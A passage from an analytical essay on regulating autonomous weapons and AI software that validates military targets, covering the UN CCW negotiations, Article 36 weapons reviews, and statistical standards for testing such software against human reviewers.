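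Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It held that IHL already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply, with voluntary exchanges about national practice and subgroups on technical and legal questions.

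India wanted structured deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating parallel sets of rules. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the Convention, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not say in its short statement whether the rules should be binding.

The argument that existing law is enough looks weaker after the September session, because Israel and Norway both accept that IHL governs these weapons but disagreed about whether a person must determine that an attack is lawful. More discussion might narrow the difference, but the Group had already spent three years on this text. Sari makes a better argument for caution, that rules based on today's division of work between people and machines will soon be outdated. That is a reason to prefer rules about what a system must be able to do over rules that list the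 tasks reserved for people.

### What states decided in November

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules but failed to get consensus, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters).

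Countries at UN talks agreed to "develop" an international pact on autonomous weapons, a word chosen because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement is "still open; it's not closed". The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

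The decision goes further than the previous mandate, under which the Group only formulated elements, but it doesn't commit any state to a treaty. The same consensus rule will apply in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention, for example through the UN General Assembly, where no single country can veto a vote. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that called for negotiations. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was also negotiated outside the Convention, and the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty written without these countries could be stronger, but it would not bind the forces most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

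### Why targeting software falls outside the talks

Every version of the definition requires the system to engage a target, meaning to attack it. Decision-support software doesn't do that, so the draft wouldn't cover a program that validated the drone warehouse, or Lavender and Maven as people have described them.

As under the American directive, the bomb that hits the warehouse would probably be outside the rules, because the pilot who enters the coordinates has arguably determined the specific target.

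The draft might apply to software that sends targets straight to a weapon. It covers "functionally integrated" components, and Sari notes that the autonomous functions may be in a part of the system other than the weapon. If a headquarters program chose buildings as targets and sent the list to armed drones with nobody in between, the program and the drones together could meet the definition. An army could avoid meeting it by having an officer forward the list.

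The gap also affects safeguards against automation bias. The December draft asked states to prevent and reduce it as far as possible, but only for autonomous weapons. An officer who reviews hundreds of targets proposed by a program at headquarters is at least as exposed to this bias.

Other forums cover such software but have produced no binding rules. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that also covers decision-support systems and asks states to train users to reduce automation bias. The General Assembly has also begun a wider discussion of military AI under resolution 80/58, including informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch prepared its criticism of statistical inference in targeting for those exchanges, according to AI Catalog's *Human Rights Watch Briefs UN on Risks of AI*.

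States could extend the CCW text to any system that decides, without human judgement, that a particular person or object is a lawful target. The text would then cover validation at headquarters, but not software that only sorts images or schedules aircraft. This rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see how an officer used a program in a secure headquarters, whereas they can examine a captured drone.

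## What would a system have to prove before its validations could be relied on?

Neither IHL nor the Geneva draft sets a performance standard for software that validates targets, so armed forces would have to derive one from the duty to verify targets. Most states and experts agree that users of an autonomous weapon must know enough about how it works, and how it will interact with its surroundings, to reasonably foresee and limit its effects (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, 2023). States disagree about how much knowledge is enough. A commander who relies on a validation program at headquarters faces the same problem, and can get most of that knowledge only from tests.

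SIPRI (2025) defines reliability as working as intended for a given time in a given environment. A claim that a validator is 98 percent accurate omits both. Testers can check the claim only if the supplier also names the kind of target, the region and the intelligence sources the software needs.

### Requirements that testers could check

The table turns Sari's four components of verification into requirements for software.

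| Component | What the system must do | Evidence that it does so | When it must stop and refer the target to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search all reasonably available sources, and trace each fact to the original observation and its date | Testers hide an old sighting in a newly dated summary, and the system reports the sighting's true age | A key fact is too old or has no traceable origin, or a relevant database is offline |
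| Assessing reliability | Count reports with the same origin only once, and give confidence scores that match how often it is right | A duplicate report leaves the score unchanged; about 95 of every 100 test targets scored at 95 percent turn out to be lawful | Credible sources conflict, nothing independent supports the main source, or the case is unlike the test cases |
| Legal characterisation | Apply the definition of a military objective, check for protected sites and other prohibitions, and treat the target as protected in case of doubt | Military lawyers accept its reasons as well as its answers in unfamiliar cases, including clinics missing from the no-strike list | Confidence is below the threshold, the evidence does not establish the target's use, or a protected site is too close |
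| Individuation | Match the approved target to the object about to be struck, and repeat all the checks for as long as anyone can stop the strike | Testers substitute a similar building, or change what the target is used for after approval, and the system notices | It loses track of the target, detects a change, or reaches its limits on place, time or target type |

A weapon without a data link can't refer a problem to a person, so it has to break off the attack. At headquarters, the target has to come off the list until somebody resolves the problem. A warning that staff can dismiss is not enough, because according to CNN's sources, commanders preparing for the war with Iran bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

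The limits on place, time and target type should match what the testers covered. If they tested the software only on air defence radars in one province, the commander could let it confirm such radars there for perhaps a day at a time, but the software should give no assessment of a warehouse.

The system also has to keep a record that lets investigators reconstruct each decision. The record should include the software version, the confidence threshold and who set it, every piece of evidence, the system's reasons, and each later check up to the strike. It must hold copies of the evidence, because a link to a database entry won't show what the system used if someone has since corrected the entry. Testers could check the record by asking investigators who don't know the case to explain the decision from it. They could also run the same target folder through the same version several times, since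 a language model may give different answers each time.

In the design by Zurek and colleagues, each legal test has its own module with clear inputs and outputs. A commander could delegate one test to the system and keep the others, and testers could find out which module fails. They would still need to test the whole system, because small error rates at each step add up.

### What an Article 36 review covers

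Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from study and development through to acquisition and adoption. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers must reject a weapon that would always be unlawful and set conditions for one that would be unlawful only in some circumstances. A state may assign the review to a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field, although Buchan doubts that commanders would have the technical knowledge to review AI.

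Many states seem to neglect this duty. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although they aren't parties, and the United States treats its reviews as policy, not a duty under customary law. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviewers were.

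In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes the steps of a traditional weapons review: reviewers decide whether the item needs a review, check whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, apply the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, and add any limits from national policy. They don't normally consider distinction, proportionality or precautions, because the people who use the weapon apply those rules in each attack. That makes sense for an artillery shell, but when a program validates targets, the most important question is whether it can apply those rules, and a traditional review would leave that out.

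Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional review". Reviewers identify the targeting rules that govern each of the software's functions, decide what standard of compliance to require, and obtain performance data. They test each function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and may find that it performs lawfully in one situation but not in another. They also decide how much human control it needs and who is responsible for it. A validator might then be approved to validate radars in open country but not warehouses in a town.

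According to the ICRC, reviewers can approve an autonomous weapon only if it is understandable, predictable and explainable enough for them to anticipate how it will operate. Good test results do not replace an explanation, and Buchan warns that without one, a system's compliance may be "more luck than judgement". For example, Shaya's radar network could identify vehicles from the ground around them. If the developers can't explain a system well enough, reviewers may restrict it to stable surroundings or defensive tasks, require direct human control at all times, or reject it.

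### Whether the review reaches targeting software

Article 36 clearly requires a review of autonomous weapons, but SIPRI considers it less clear how far the article covers decision-support software. The answer depends largely on the definition of "means", which Buchan takes to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On that definition, Lavender and the Gospel need a review because they help staff find targets, even though people make the final decisions. A program that only maps terrain would not need one. Buchan cites an article by Copeland and two co-authors in support.

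Buchan also reports that Klaudia Klonowska takes a slightly different view. Klonowska implies that such software can be a means of warfare, but concludes that it is at least a method, which is enough to require a review. SIPRI reports that the ICRC considers software a means if it is integrated into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how forces use their weapons.

These arguments are stronger for a validator than for Lavender, because a validator would determine which targets forces may attack, while Lavender only suggests them. National practice is a bigger obstacle. Buchan notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a validator could escape legal review for the same reason it might escape senior approval under Directive 3000.09.

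Australia has gone further than most states. The third part of its revised guide applies Copeland's functional step to new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. In March 2024, Copeland expected a trial of 12 to 24 months. An Australian Department of Defence instruction requires a legal review of new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare before they enter service. If Australian lawyers accept Buchan's definition, the instruction covers a validator.

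Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja would avoid the argument over definitions. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they recommend asking whether international law regulates any of the software's functions and, if so, whether the software can comply. International law plainly regulates validation, since the purpose of validation is to apply that law.

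An Article 36 review would not have solved every problem in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria, because the difficulty lies more in how the army used them. A review would therefore also have to set conditions for the people using the software, such as a minimum time for checking each target and a maximum number of targets each person may check per day.

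### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. In Buchan's view, a material change makes an existing system new. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Buchan therefore rejects continuous review. The Australian guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC requires a new review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

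Waiting for legal review can be dangerous in combat. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the opposing force's weapon sensors stop recognising the tanks, and that force needs new software within hours. Under Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough ask when retraining a system on new enemy tactics should count as such a change. One of their proposals is to approve a base system centrally and let lawyers in the theatre of war review the modifications.

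The size of an update does not show whether it is material. A small amount of retraining could help the software recognise tanks covered in tyres but also make it mistake a scrap dealer's lorry for one. Lowering the confidence threshold from 95 to 90 percent changes no code, but the system will approve more targets on weaker evidence. A sensible rule would be to repeat the tests after every change and send the lawyers any change that affects which targets the system approves. The testers would need fresh cases each time, because developers who keep correcting mistakes on the same cases will eventually fit the software to them.

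A new use can also require a review. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video before operators experimented with it and repurposed it for targeting.

Software that keeps learning in the field is the hardest to prove reliable. Two copies may learn different things, and a review after a month of fighting comes too late for that month's strikes. The simplest solution is to stop the learning before deployment. Otherwise, developers have to limit it so tightly that each review covers everything the system could learn before the next one. Learning is much less dangerous when it makes the system require more evidence to validate a target rather than less.

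### What testing can and can't show

To score a validator, testers need to know what each target really was, and in war they rarely do. They could compare its decisions with those of experienced staff, but that would measure agreement with the staff rather than accuracy. If staff had wrongly approved 10 of 100 targets and judged the rest correctly, a perfect validator would score 90 percent, while one that matched every staff decision, including the mistakes, would score 100 percent.

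Testers can check a system's validations more reliably on buildings in the force's own country, because they can go inside, or in exercises where soldiers set up real and fake workshops. Captured towns provide more realistic cases, although the enemy may have emptied the buildings before leaving. Inspectors can learn less from a bombed building, and nobody may ever visit one that the staff rejected as a target.

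Results from the test site may not hold in combat. A change of scenery ruined the accuracy of Shaya's network, and in war an enemy is also trying to cause errors. Buchan mentions attacks that alter a school bus so that software classifies it as a military vehicle. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that simulations can't fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle. A force could instead run the validator alongside its staff in a real conflict without acting on the results. This would provide realistic conditions, but the testers still wouldn't know the true status of most targets.

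The company that built the system may own some of the best performance data. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary interests can prevent companies from sharing it with governments, so a government buying a system would do well to write access into the contract.

A validator that makes no errors in testing may still have an error rate above zero. Suppose it wrongly approves a share *p* of civilian buildings. The chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* independent civilian buildings is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without an error, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

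If a validator wrongly approves none of 300 civilian buildings in a test, this shows only that its error rate on such buildings is below about 1 percent. If only one candidate in 50 were a lawful target, an error rate just under 1 percent could still make a third of its approvals wrong. For 90 percent of approvals to be correct in that case, a validator that recognised 95 percent of lawful targets could wrongly approve no more than about one civilian building in 460. To show this, a test would need about 1,400 civilian buildings if the validator made no mistakes, or about 2,200 if it made one.

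The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 30 pictures each of ten buildings, and the software got either all or none of the pictures of each building right, there would be only ten independent trials, and the error rate could be as high as 26 percent. If the testers used 300 different buildings, 50 from each of six types such as schools and warehouses, the upper limit on the error rate for any one type would be about 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same, so testers have to restart the count when the enemy changes tactics or the developers change the software.

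These demands are much easier to meet for some targets than for others. A force can test recognition of a known type of radar thousands of times, because the equipment itself shows what it is. To test judgements about drone workshops, the force would need thousands of ordinary warehouses whose contents somebody had checked.

### Whether matching people is good enough

A validator could be required to do at least as well as a trained person, and the argument for this standard is strong. IHL requires people to take reasonable care and allows for honest mistakes. If a force rejected software because it was imperfect and kept using people who made more mistakes, more civilians would die.

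Hardly anyone knows how often people get validation wrong. Armed forces don't publish how often their boards approve civilian targets, and most probably never measure it. The best outside evidence comes from the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for a 2017 investigation in The New York Times Magazine. They found that one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

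That suggests about one strike in ten killed civilians at a place with no apparent military target. This rate is only a rough guide to validation errors because the sites came from one region, fighters may have left before the journalists arrived, and some mistakes may have happened after validation.

A force could compare its own reviewers with the software by giving both the same target folders, with answers that testers had confirmed. This would take a lot of staff time. If people wrongly approved 4 percent of civilian buildings and the software 2 percent, each would have to judge about 1,140 such buildings for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per folder, the reviewers would need about 2,280 hours.

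The result of comparing software with human reviewers would also depend on who the reviewers were and how much time they had. Software could easily beat an officer who has 20 seconds per target without being better than an analyst who has an afternoon and can request another drone flight. Since the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, the software should be compared with the best review the force could practicably provide, including a review by people and software together.

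A validator with the same average error rate as human analysts could still cause a much worse disaster. A hundred analysts will make many different mistakes, and one may notice what another missed. But if a hundred headquarters run the same program, a single fault can put the same kind of civilian building on every target list on the same night. That risk is a reason to demand a lower error rate from the validator or to introduce it in one headquarters at a time.

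Outperforming people isn't enough if people are doing badly. If a third of the targets that a hurried staff approved were civilian, software that cut that share to a quarter would be an improvement, but its approvals would still fall short of reasonable certainty. Meeting an absolute standard isn't enough on its own either, because software could meet it even when adding a human reviewer would have halved the remaining errors.

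A validator's approvals should have to give the commander the certainty that the law requires about each target and be at least as accurate as the best feasible review involving people. Testers should also count the lawful targets it rejects, since a program that rejected everything would never approve a civilian building but would be useless to the commander.
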